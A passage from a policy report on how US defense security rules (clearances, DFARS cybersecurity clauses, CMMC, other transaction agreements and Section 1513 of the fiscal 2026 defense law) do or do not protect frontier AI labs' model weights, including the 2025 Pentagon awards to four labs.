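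Resolving alerts is harder than raising them. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that alert cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. Industry representatives told DCSA that some of the people concerned were still working in trusted positions, with no reliable timeline for a decision. While it is open, even an alert that turns out to be trivial can stop someone from moving to a new classified program. The council rates the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

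Checks on cleared employees cover their lives outside the lab. They might reveal an arrest or a sudden debt, but they do not monitor the training cluster, so they are less useful against someone who copies weights and has an otherwise clean record.

### Why most foreign researchers are out of reach

Only US citizens, including naturalized citizens, qualify for a personnel clearance. Permanent residents are not eligible, however long they have lived in the country. Under SEAD 4, holding a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify anyone.

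The exception is a limited access authorization, which lets a foreign citizen see specified classified information for one program and ends when that program does. The person must have rare skills that the contract urgently needs, and no suitable American may be readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information, nuclear weapons data and anything the government could not release to the person's home country. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* adds that a senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the request, and that the person goes through the same tier of investigation as someone seeking Top Secret access.

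A lab could use this for one foreign specialist on a Secret project, but not for a whole research team. Suppose Maya's husband is an engineer at the same lab, with the same access to its commercial weights. The government would consider him as one of Maya's foreign contacts, but the lab could not request a clearance for him. If he became a US citizen, the lab could request one only once he had classified work to do.

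## Cybersecurity rules in ordinary defense contracts

Much of what the Pentagon buys is unclassified, so people can work on it without a clearance. Maya's husband could join an unclassified project at the lab, although he might still be barred from seeing documents with certain markings. The security rules in these contracts apply mainly to the computers that hold the government's information.

### What the standard clause requires

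The Pentagon puts the same cybersecurity clause in nearly all its contracts. The clause comes from DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires contractors to protect "covered defense information". In practice this means controlled unclassified information (CUI) connected with the contract, whether the Pentagon supplied it or the contractor collected or produced it during the work.

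Any unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits this information for a contractor is a "covered contractor information system". With a few exceptions, it must meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Pentagon still uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements. Among other things, the contractor must limit access to authorized users, use multifactor login, keep logs, and screen people before they can use a system with CUI on it. The standard lets the company decide how thorough that screening is.

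A well-run technology company will already do many of these things. The standard is mainly meant to keep CUI confidential, so it is less useful against someone who wants to tamper with a model or its training data.

A companion standard, NIST SP 800-172, adds protection against skilled, well-funded attackers who stay hidden in a network for months, as state hacking groups do. Its measures include a security operations center staffed around the clock and regular searches for intruders who have gotten past other defenses. The standard contract clause does not require any of these measures.

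### When a contractor has to report a break-in

A contractor that discovers a cyber incident on a covered system must report it to the Pentagon within 72 hours. It must also identify which computers, accounts and data the attackers compromised, and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. If it isolates any malicious software, it must send a sample to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center. Officials can also ask for access to equipment for their own forensic work. Under *Subpart 204.73*, the instructions for contracting officers, an incident report is not by itself evidence of poor security, so companies have one less reason to avoid reporting.

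The clause fits companies like IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for missile defense systems, because IEH's sensitive information is largely what the Pentagon wants to protect. In August 2026, IEH disclosed that a phishing attack had exposed an employee's mailbox, including engineering documents and possibly export-controlled data, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log of events kept by the compliance software company Secureframe.

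If hackers copied a frontier lab's newest weights from a research cluster that held no CUI, the clause would not normally require the lab to report the theft. If they had also broken into the lab's CUI server, the lab would have to report the incident and check other systems they might have entered, including the cluster. But it would be checking for stolen CUI, and could complete the review without finding out whether the weights had been copied.

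The definition of a cyber incident covers only actions taken through computer networks, so it would exclude some thefts, such as a researcher explaining a training method to a competitor in person.

### Subcontractors, cloud services and off-the-shelf products

A contractor must put the same clause into any subcontract that involves covered defense information, even one for a commercial product. A lab could therefore be bound by the clause without dealing with the Pentagon directly.

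A lab could also come under similar duties through a customer. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer uses a lab's hosted model to summarize repair reports that contain CUI, which then pass through the servers that run the model. If the lab is acting as an outside cloud provider, the manufacturer has to make sure the lab meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate and will cooperate in reporting incidents. Moderate is the middle of FedRAMP's three main levels, one below the High standard in RAND's SL4. The lab would have to secure the servers to that standard, which would also help protect the copy of the weights on them. If the manufacturer instead used the model through a large cloud company's government service, the cloud company would do much of this work.

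The clause applies to most commercial products and services, unlike the proposed ownership rule for unclassified contracts. Contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items are exempt. The purchasing rules define these items as products that sell in substantial quantities to the public and that the government buys unmodified. A model that a lab has trained further for the Army would not qualify. It is less clear whether a subscription to the lab's ordinary chatbot would, because the definition covers items of supply and a subscription seems more like a service.

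Even without the exemption, the clause might not impose any security requirements on a lab. If the Army never puts CUI into the chatbot, the lab has no covered system to protect, even if its contract contains the clause. Other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement regulations, may not contain the clause at all.

### Why a lab's best weights are usually out of scope

The federal regulation limits CUI to information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and the Department of War's *About CMMC* repeats this definition. The regulation also excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems if that information neither came from the government nor was made for the government. A lab's commercial weights normally fit that exclusion.

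Using the weights on a defense contract doesn't turn them into CUI. The clause covers information that a contractor has used in its work only if that information already needs protection as controlled technical information or under another CUI category. If the lab gives the Pentagon a copy of the weights, officials might have to treat that copy as the lab's confidential business information, but the lab wouldn't have to treat the original that way.

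Suppose a lab wins a contract to adapt a model so that mechanics can ask it about aircraft repairs. The Pentagon supplies repair manuals marked as CUI. The rules would probably apply to the lab's systems as follows:

| What the lab has | Connection with CUI | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Server that stores the manuals | Holds CUI | In scope |
| Cluster that trains the model on the manuals | Processes CUI | In scope |
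| Weights of the adapted model | Made for the contract and may reproduce parts of the manuals | Probably CUI, so any system that stores them is in scope |
| Login system that controls access to the manuals | Holds no CUI but protects the server that does | In scope for the security it provides |
| Research cluster with an unreleased model | None, if the lab keeps it separate | Out of scope |
| Researchers' notes on new training methods | None | Out of scope |

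Of the items in the table, the login system is the most promising way for defense contracts to help protect frontier models. If the lab uses the same system to control access to its research cluster, improvements it makes for the contract will help protect the cluster too. The same would be true of shared logging or a shared security team. But, as with classified work, the lab can avoid most of this overlap by building a small, separate environment for CUI with its own accounts.

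Contractors often have trouble telling what counts as CUI. Secureframe reports that several industry groups complained to the Pentagon in August 2026 about unclear or inconsistent marking. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office called the problem the "most frequently cited concern" of small firms. Cautious customers sometimes respond by imposing the rules on suppliers that will never handle CUI. This could leave a lab with more covered systems than it needs, for reasons unrelated to the value of its models.

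### Hosting a model in a government cloud

Under the standard clause, a lab or cloud company that runs a cloud service on the Pentagon's behalf must instead follow a separate clause, DFARS 252.239-7010. The Pentagon assigns these services impact levels based on how sensitive the information is. It no longer uses levels 1 and 3.

| Level | Information it can handle | What hosting a model there requires |
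|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other low-risk information that is not CUI | Roughly FedRAMP Moderate; the servers can also serve ordinary customers over the internet |
| IL4 | CUI | Additional controls, strong separation between customers, and a connection through a Pentagon-approved gateway |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Servers physically separate from those of customers outside government |
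| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret | Separate infrastructure on the Secret network, run by cleared US citizens |

Top Secret systems are outside this scale and have their own rules.

A lab can install its model in a cloud that Amazon, Microsoft or another provider already runs at the right level, so it doesn't have to build its own. At IL5, the lab's weights would be on servers that ordinary customers cannot share. At IL6, the lab's engineers would need clearances to maintain the model, and they could not log in from their usual workstations.

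As with a copy on a classified network, these protections don't cover the original weights, because the impact level applies to the cloud service and not to the model. An "IL5 model" is a model installed in an IL5 cloud, and the same weights may be much less protected elsewhere.

### CMMC: checking that contractors comply

The clause sets requirements for contractors, but for years the Pentagon mostly relied on them to assess their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to add independent checks. The Pentagon announced it in 2019, and GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) dates its establishment to 2020. Congress had also ordered a consistent cybersecurity framework for the defense industry, with a deadline of February 2020, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

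An interim rule took effect that November. A year later the Pentagon announced a simpler version, CMMC 2.0, which cut the original five levels to three. The rule that sets out the program took effect on December 16, 2024, and the rule that lets officials include its requirements in contracts followed on November 10, 2025.

| Level | Information covered | Requirements | Check under the original plan | Check during the suspension |
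|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic measures | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | Self-assessment or an outside assessor every three years, depending on the contract | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programs | Level 2 plus 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors | Contracts may not require this level |

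Federal contract information is a broader category than CUI. It includes most nonpublic information that a company receives from the government or produces for it under a contract, such as a draft report. A lab with a Pentagon contract would probably hold some, but the weights of its commercial models would not normally qualify.

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. In the first, which began in November 2025, contracts would mostly require self-assessments, though officials could demand an outside assessment. The second phase, starting on November 10, 2026, would have made outside assessments a much more common condition of contracts involving CUI and let officials begin to require Level 3.

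### The suspension and what has happened since

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and put the later ones on hold. It also withdrew powers that officials had during the first phase. According to the law firm McDermott's alert *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026), program managers may now ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2. Contracting officers must remove stricter requirements from current solicitations, and from existing contracts when next modifying them or before extending them.

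The Pentagon said that CMMC was too expensive for small companies and that there were too few assessors. According to Secureframe, the Pentagon relied on cost figures of about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. There were roughly 100 approved assessment companies for more than 120,000 small businesses. By March 2026, these companies had issued only 1,074 Level 2 certificates.

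Contractors must still follow the standard clause, meet NIST SP 800-171, report incidents within 72 hours, and file their self-assessments. A senior company official must confirm each year that the company still complies. Government assessors can still inspect selected contractors, but a contractor is no longer certain to face an outside assessment.

Opinion on the pause was divided. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Katie Arrington, who previously held the same post, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in their business, told the Pentagon that CMMC's market-based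 approach was "the converse of bureaucracy".

Companies may spend more on meeting the security requirements than on outside assessment. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's account of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Some companies complained about assessors' fees, but many pointed to software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and confusion about what they had to protect. Most of these other costs come from the security requirements, which the Pentagon has not suspended.

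The reform task force was due to finish its review in September and report soon afterward. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had set out several short-term and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, and clearer explanations of which systems are in scope. Longer-term options include giving credit for work done under other security frameworks, making deadlines for fixing gaps more flexible, and moving to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form. None of these was official policy at the end of October, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision since.

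The arguments for the pause have little to do with frontier labs, since a few hundred thousand dollars is a serious cost for a machine shop but trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet the pause applies to the labs too, and it removes Level 3, the only level with measures aimed specifically at state hackers. Even if the Pentagon restored the whole program, assessors would look at a lab's CUI systems and would have no reason to inspect a separate research cluster. Extending CMMC to AI, as Congress ordered the Pentagon to do in Section 1513, would matter more to labs than restarting the second phase.

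Civilian agencies may soon impose similar duties. In June 2026 federal purchasing officials proposed a CUI rule for nearly all government contractors, which they hoped to finish by the end of the year. It would again require incident reports within 72 hours and exempt off-the-shelf items. It would use the newer Revision 3 of the standard, so a lab with both military and civilian customers might have to satisfy two versions. Each agency would list the information to protect on a standard form, but the list would not normally include a lab's own weights.

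### What happens to contractors that lie

The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. A contractor that bills the Pentagon while misrepresenting its cybersecurity can be liable even if nobody has broken into its systems. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, so engineers who know that their company's security self-assessment is false have a financial reason to report it.

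In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, agreed to pay $507,144 over allegations that it had failed to put required controls in place for almost four years. Secureframe reports that government assessors scored the company at −170. A perfect score under NIST SP 800-171 is 110, and the lowest possible is −203.

Other cases show how inaccurate a contractor's self-assessment can be. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, paid $4.6 million in March 2025. It had reported a score of 104 and took almost a year to correct it after a consultant put the real figure at −142. Georgia Tech's research arm agreed to pay $875,000 in September 2025. The government alleged that it had submitted a score for an imaginary campus-wide system instead of the real systems that held defense information.

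The largest of these recent settlements is also the closest to a lab's situation, because it concerned an internal development system. Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million in May 2025. The government alleged that Raytheon had used the system for unclassified work on 29 defense contracts without the required protections. A former engineering director brought the case and received a share of the settlement.

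A frontier lab could easily afford any of these sums, although it might also lose contracts and see its executives embarrassed in a fraud case. The larger limit is that liability depends on what the lab has promised the government. The lab could face a claim if it falsely certified the server with the repair manuals. But the Pentagon would have no false statement to sue over if the lab left its best unreleased model on a badly protected cluster that held no government information and was not covered by any promise to the government.

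## Other transaction agreements and the 2025 awards to four labs

The Pentagon's best-known deals with frontier labs are the awards it made in June and July 2025 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It used other transaction agreements rather than ordinary procurement contracts. Other transaction agreements cover research or prototypes and are exempt from most procurement regulations. They are legally binding, but the standard cybersecurity clause is among the regulations that don't apply to these agreements, so a lab is bound by it only if officials write it in.

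### How the authority works

NASA pioneered these agreements after 1958, and Congress first let part of the Pentagon use them in 1989. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the money the Pentagon committed through them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions* notes that a March 2025 memorandum made them the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. An executive order the next month directed the Pentagon to prefer them more widely.

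Two sections of Title 10 of the US Code authorize other transaction agreements. Section 4021 covers research, for which the government should pay no more than half the cost where practicable, since the results are supposed to have commercial uses too. Section 4022 covers prototypes, and the Pentagon used it for the 2025 awards to the four labs.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines prototype projects to include proofs of concept, business processes and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". The project must also be directly relevant to making Pentagon staff more effective or improving military equipment. If the Army tried out a lab's commercial model on maintenance records, that could count as a prototype project even if nobody changed the weights.

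The Pentagon can use Section 4022 only if the project meets one of four conditions: a "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part; all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors; sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost; or a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

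A company counts as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has done no Pentagon work subject to full coverage under the government's cost accounting standards. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) explains that full coverage starts at about $50 million of the relevant contracts, and that commercial contracts don't count. GAO therefore lists Microsoft as nontraditional, although Microsoft received $1.7 billion through these agreements in four years. A frontier lab can usually qualify for such an agreement without a partner or cost sharing.

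Larger deals need more senior approval. If the Pentagon expects a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that an other transaction agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must decide, and Congress gets 30 days' notice.

For a lab, the most valuable part of the authority may be that the Pentagon can follow a prototype with a production award to the same company without a new competition, provided that it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded. For software, production can mean wider use. An official can declare one part of a project successful while the rest is unfinished, and other parts of the Pentagon can then make their own follow-on awards. A lab whose assistant did well in one office could therefore supply much of the department without bidding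 again. The follow-on award can be either an other transaction agreement or a standard contract, and a standard contract would bring back the usual cybersecurity clause.

### Which security terms apply

Some security rules apply to a lab under any kind of agreement. Others apply only if both sides agree to them, and a few possible terms have no standard version.

| Term | When it applies to an other transaction agreement | What it covers |
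|---|---|---|
| Rules for classified information | Whenever the work involves it | Classified information, and the people and systems that handle it |
| Export law | Always, whoever the customer is | Transfers of controlled technology to foreigners |
| Bans on certain suppliers | When the statute behind the ban applies | Risky equipment and software |
| Standard cybersecurity clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | If negotiated in | Systems that hold CUI |
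| CMMC | If negotiated in | Checks on those systems |
| Incident reports and most audits | If negotiated in | Whatever the agreement specifies |
| Protection of the lab's own weights | If negotiated in, probably rarely | Whatever the agreement specifies |

Other transaction agreements follow the same rules for classified information as contracts do. The Department of Defense guide requires officials to apply Part 117 to any agreement that involves classified information, so the facility and personnel clearances are the same and have the same limits. The supplier bans include Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 defense law, which is aimed at certain Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment.

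A lab with one of these agreements can still have cybersecurity duties for unclassified work. The guide says that officials should ensure compliance with NIST SP 800-171 when an agreement involves CUI. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8582.01* (2019) is broader, requiring suitable terms for nonpublic Pentagon information in all contracts, grants and "other legal agreements". The Department of the Air Force's *AFGM2021-16-01* (2021) told officials to make contractors' systems meet the network security requirements for CUI, and it mentioned other transactions by name.

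But these are instructions to officials. If an official forgets a term or accepts a weaker one, the lab is probably bound only by what it signed. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and the Pentagon's right to ask for forensic access come from the standard clause, so an agreement that required only the NIST SP 800-171 security standard would leave both out.

CMMC has a similar gap. Inside Government Contracts' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program Final Rule Announced* (2025) explains that certification applies through contracts that contain DFARS 252.204-7021. An other transaction agreement doesn't include that clause unless someone adds it. According to PubKGroup's *Cyber and Other Transaction Agreements*, Arrington said as the Pentagon's chief information security officer for acquisition that these agreements would be subject to CMMC. While the second phase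 is suspended, applying CMMC to them could add at most a self-assessment.

Audits are mostly negotiable, and the guide advises against them when the price is fixed. The main exception is that an agreement providing for payments above $5 million must let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the company's records. This requirement doesn't apply to a company that has signed no other agreement giving the government audit access in the past year, and the contracting office can waive the requirement if it tells Congress why. The right covers only records, so GAO couldn't use it to test whether somebody could break into a training cluster.

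Section 4022 does not prevent the Pentagon from asking labs to protect model weights. Unlike the standard clause, an agreement could require SL3 security for every system that holds the model's original weights, or a report within 72 hours if the lab suspects that someone has copied them. GAO describes the starting point for these negotiations as a "blank sheet of paper", so the terms can be stricter or looser than the standard clause.

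The guide's security advice doesn't include any term of this kind, so such terms are probably rare. The main protection it describes for a company's own secrets is an exemption from public records requests. For five years, the Pentagon does not have to release proposals, confidential business plans or certain technical information that a company submitted to win an award. The Pentagon could therefore refuse a competitor's request for a lab's plans, but the exemption wouldn't stop a spy from stealing them.

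### What the four labs received

OpenAI's award came first, on June 16, 2025. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the other three on July 14 and gave a ceiling of $200 million for each of the four companies. Records in HigherGov, a database of government contracts, show what the office had actually committed:

| Lab | Company named in the award | Period | Ceiling | Committed, with date of record |
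|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 16, 2025 to June 15, 2027 | $200 million | $2.0 million (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $200 million | $2.0 million (August 2025) |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $200 million | $2.0 million (August 2025) |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC, apparently | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $200 million | $2.0 million (August 2025) |

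Attributing the last row to xAI requires a small inference. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* names only AIQ Phase, a San Francisco company. But the award has the same form and value as the others and the next number in the series, and xAI is the only one of the four announced labs that doesn't appear elsewhere in the records.

Each lab received a fixed-price prototype agreement. HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) both describe the award as competed and as involving a nontraditional contractor. The labs therefore seem to have met the competition requirement for a follow-on award. Because the price is fixed, the agreements would normally contain no audit terms under the Pentagon's guidance.

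The headline figure was misleading, because the Pentagon initially committed only $1,999,998 to each lab, about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's award with big Pentagon technology contracts that spread their headline sums over many years and guarantee only a small part. The award's estimated completion date of July 2026 suggested that the money would be spent quickly. But HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar. OpenAI had meanwhile won a separate agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training". According to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, Cyber Command had committed the full $3.5 million by October 2025, more than OpenAI had been promised under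 the $200 million award.

A large gap between an agreement's ceiling and the money actually committed is not unusual. The Army's agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets was originally worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. By April 2025, the Army had scaled the program back and had committed about $1.4 billion.

The stated work was broad. CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with limited supervision, for both warfighting and office work. OpenAI mentioned cyber defense and analysis of acquisition data (GovCon Wire, *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*), and TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* adds health care for service members. Google offered its specialized AI chips and cloud infrastructure along with its models (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector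 awarded $200 million contract*). xAI announced its award alongside a set of products called Grok for Government (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*).

Anthropic described the work with the clearest consequences for security. It planned to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning existing models trained further on the Pentagon's data. As with the repair manuals, any CUI in that data would probably bring the training system and the new weights into scope, but in this case only if the agreement contained terms that required this.

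### What the public can see of the terms

The Pentagon's announcement mentions no security terms. The award records give the price, dates and type of competition for each deal, but not the text of the agreement. The public therefore cannot tell from these sources whether the four labs accepted the standard clause, a variation on it, or something stricter.

One condition did become public. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every Pentagon use of the company's models had to follow its policies, which the official said prohibit using the models to develop or use weapons. This kind of condition limits what the customer may do with the models but doesn't protect their weights.

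The labs' proposals may stay confidential until around 2030 because of the five-year exemption. The exemption doesn't obviously cover signed agreements, so a journalist or researcher could request one. The Pentagon might black out the commercial and security details, though, and those could well be the parts that matter most here.

The systems that a security promise covers can also depend on which company signs it. OpenAI and Google received their awards through separate public-sector companies. A promise by OpenAI Public Sector LLC to protect its own systems might not bind whichever OpenAI company runs the training clusters, unless the agreement says so. Anthropic's award went to Anthropic PBC itself, so a broadly worded promise could more easily apply to its research systems.

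### Models on classified networks in 2026

Some frontier models were running on classified networks before the 2025 awards. In July 2025, Anthropic said that the defense software company Palantir had built Claude into work on such networks, and that national security agencies were using custom Claude models, called Claude Gov, on Amazon's cloud. Google was authorized to host data up to Top Secret on an "air-gapped" version of its cloud, which is disconnected from outside networks.

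In 2026 OpenAI and xAI moved into classified work as well. OpenAI had previously concentrated on unclassified government uses but won a Pentagon contract to supply models for classified operations, LexisNexis reports. By then the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over contract terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that xAI also reached a deal to run its Grok chatbot on classified systems. OpenAI then partnered with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to sell to the government. An earlier change to its Microsoft agreement had allowed it to use rival clouds for national security customers.

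A lab can use a cloud company's approved classified infrastructure, but a model on an isolated network can't send questions back to the lab's own servers. The lab therefore has to put a copy of the weights on that network and trust whoever operates the machines that hold it. This gives thieves another target, though the copy is probably harder to steal than the original.

The lab's cleared engineers work with both copies of the model. When the lab releases a better version, someone with a clearance has to help install it and check that it works. If the model fails on a classified document, the uncleared researchers who trained it can't look at the document to find out why. Maya, the research engineer with the Top Secret project, might be one of the few people who understand both the model and the problem. The government would monitor her through continuous vetting, but it wouldn't monitor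 most of the people who made the weights she installed.

This matters more for sabotage than for theft. If somebody tampered with a model during its commercial training, the classified network would receive an already compromised model. Isolating the network would help keep the weights from leaving it but would not undo the tampering. The Pentagon therefore has its own reason to care about security on the lab's training cluster, even if it regards theft of commercial weights as the lab's problem. An agreement for a classified deployment would be a natural place to ask for evidence that nobody had interfered with the weights before delivery.

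### What light terms gain and what they cost

The case for light terms is that they speed up awards and attract companies that dislike government paperwork. The Pentagon's guide describes an Air Force project to modernize the software at its air operations centers, which went from proposal to award in 129 days. An early application from the project, used to schedule aerial refueling, saved about $200,000 a day in fuel. Space Force officials told GAO that a prototype agreement had cut two to three months from a selection process they expected to take five months. Officials at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, said such agreements had helped them attract and keep companies that would not otherwise have worked with them.

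These are officials' accounts of their own programs, and the figures for new suppliers are less persuasive than they look. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements that reported significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. But the Pentagon couldn't tell GAO how much of the money those contractors received, and the category includes Microsoft. Ten recipients accounted for 57 percent of the total, though four of them pass most of the money on to consortium members.

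The argument is stronger for frontier labs because they have little need for the Pentagon's money. Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million equaled only 2 percent of OpenAI's claimed annual revenue in June 2025. The $2 million that the Pentagon committed was about 0.02 percent. A lab would be unlikely to rebuild its main research cluster to SL4 for that amount, and a demand to do so might have ended the talks.

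The Pentagon has leverage beyond money, though. LexisNexis notes that large corporate customers often treat sensitive government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. The labs also had a chance at larger follow-on awards without competition. These advantages might have persuaded them to accept security terms that cost less to meet, such as a duty to report the theft of weights or an outside review of the training cluster.

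The main objection to light terms is that they weaken oversight. GAO had previously found that the agreements carry a risk of reduced accountability and transparency. Of 18 weapons programs in its 2025 report, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts before production, with officials citing better protections and more insight into costs as reasons. GAO chose the 18 deliberately, so they don't represent all such programs. But they suggest that officials who like the flexibility for a prototype often want standard terms once they depend on a product.

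When terms are negotiated individually, they depend heavily on the negotiators. The Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions* lists the lack of standard processes as a challenge for inexperienced teams. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's AI office had important vacancies and faced rumors that it might be cut or merged when it made its award to OpenAI. The office may still have negotiated well, but a standard clause would have set minimum terms regardless of who negotiated.

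Congress also can't easily check the results across the department. GAO examined 48 agreements that the Pentagon had reported as standard production contracts following on from prototypes in fiscal 2023, and found that only seven were standard contracts. The Pentagon probably can't say how many of its agreements contain a particular security term if it has trouble counting them by type.

It is harder to show that the agreements produce worse results. One program that used them, the computer system DCSA is building to support background investigations, has been delayed repeatedly. DCSA began the work under a prototype agreement in 2018 and expected the system to be fully running in 2019. It moved to a production agreement in 2021 and had committed $324 million under that agreement by April 2025. GAO had earlier criticized the program's schedule and cost estimates, but those could have gone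 wrong under any contract.

Weak remedies are a more specific problem for security. Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which sets the procedure for disputes over ordinary federal contracts, so the two sides have to decide in advance what happens if one of them breaks a promise. If a lab agreed to protect its weights but the agreement gave the Pentagon no right to end the deal or recover money, the promise might be hard to enforce.

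The guide does provide one practical tool, payment in stages as a company reaches agreed milestones. The Pentagon could make an independent security review of the training cluster one of those milestones and withhold the payment until the lab passed. Losing a payment might not worry a lab much when only $2 million is at stake. The prospect of a follow-on award could matter more, so the Pentagon might sensibly include security among the measures of a prototype's success.

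Even then, an official could overlook a failed security measure, because under the guide a prototype needs to meet only one of three tests to count as successful: it meets its main technical goals, satisfies the agreed measures, or produces an unexpectedly good result. Congress could have made security a separate requirement in Section 4022, but the fiscal 2026 defense law changed only the spelling of an official title there, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. Congress put its AI security requirements in Section 1513 of that law instead.

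## Section 1513: a contract rule that names model weights

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense law, enacted on December 18, 2025, orders the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it acquires and to make its contractors follow them. Congress listed model weights by name. Coverage depends on whether the Pentagon has acquired the AI system, whereas the rules on clearances and CUI depend on a link to government information, which a lab's commercial weights usually lack.

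### Which technology and which companies it covers

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the section's text. The section applies to any AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and to all the components involved in developing and deploying that system. Congress gave five examples: source code, model weights, details of the system's methods and algorithms, the data used to develop it, and software for evaluating its trustworthiness. The definition therefore covers the training method for any model the Pentagon acquires, even if the lab never describes that method to the Pentagon.

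The definition also seems to cover the original weights on the lab's own training cluster, which are the same numbers as the delivered copy and are clearly a component involved in development. A rule limited to the delivered copy would make much of Congress's list pointless, because labs don't normally deliver their training code or algorithms to customers. Congress also told the Pentagon to match security to the national security and foreign policy risks if someone stole the technology, and those risks are the same whichever copy the thief takes. One could still read the section as covering only the delivered copy, because its stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon from using AI. The Pentagon will have to settle the question when it writes the rules.

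Section 1513 applies to a company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology under a "contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. That wording is broad enough to cover other transaction agreements, including the 2025 awards to four labs. But Congress told the Pentagon to amend DFARS "or take other similar action", and the Pentagon could still leave those agreements out if it only amended DFARS, which doesn't bind them. To cover them, it would also have to tell its officials to write the same terms into each one.

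A lab that supplies the Pentagon through another company might also escape the requirements. When Palantir built Claude into its work on classified networks, Palantir may have had a Pentagon agreement for that work while Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not. Section 1513 doesn't mention subcontractors, so the rules would need to make contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as the standard cybersecurity clause does. A similar problem arises if a lab's public-sector subsidiary signs the agreement while the parent company trains the model and keeps the weights.

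The section also leaves "acquired" undefined. If a Pentagon office pays for access to a model on the lab's own servers, it never receives the weights. Federal purchasing rules generally treat buying a service as an acquisition, so the model would probably be covered, but a lab could argue otherwise.

### How strict the protection should be

The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems that attackers are likely to want. For these, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". These are computer systems that the government or its contractors use for military and intelligence missions or for classified information. Some are unclassified and can run in an IL5 cloud, while others are isolated Top Secret networks. "Similar" protection could therefore mean servers that ordinary customers can't share, or something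 close to RAND's SL5.

A lab couldn't keep every copy of a commercial model on an isolated network, because its customers reach the model over the internet. The Pentagon might reserve the strictest requirements for models built specially for the government. Or it might apply them wherever a lab trains and stores weights, and set milder ones for the servers that handle customer requests. Congress allowed for this by asking for requirements narrowly tailored to each technology that differ between development, deployment, storage and hosting.

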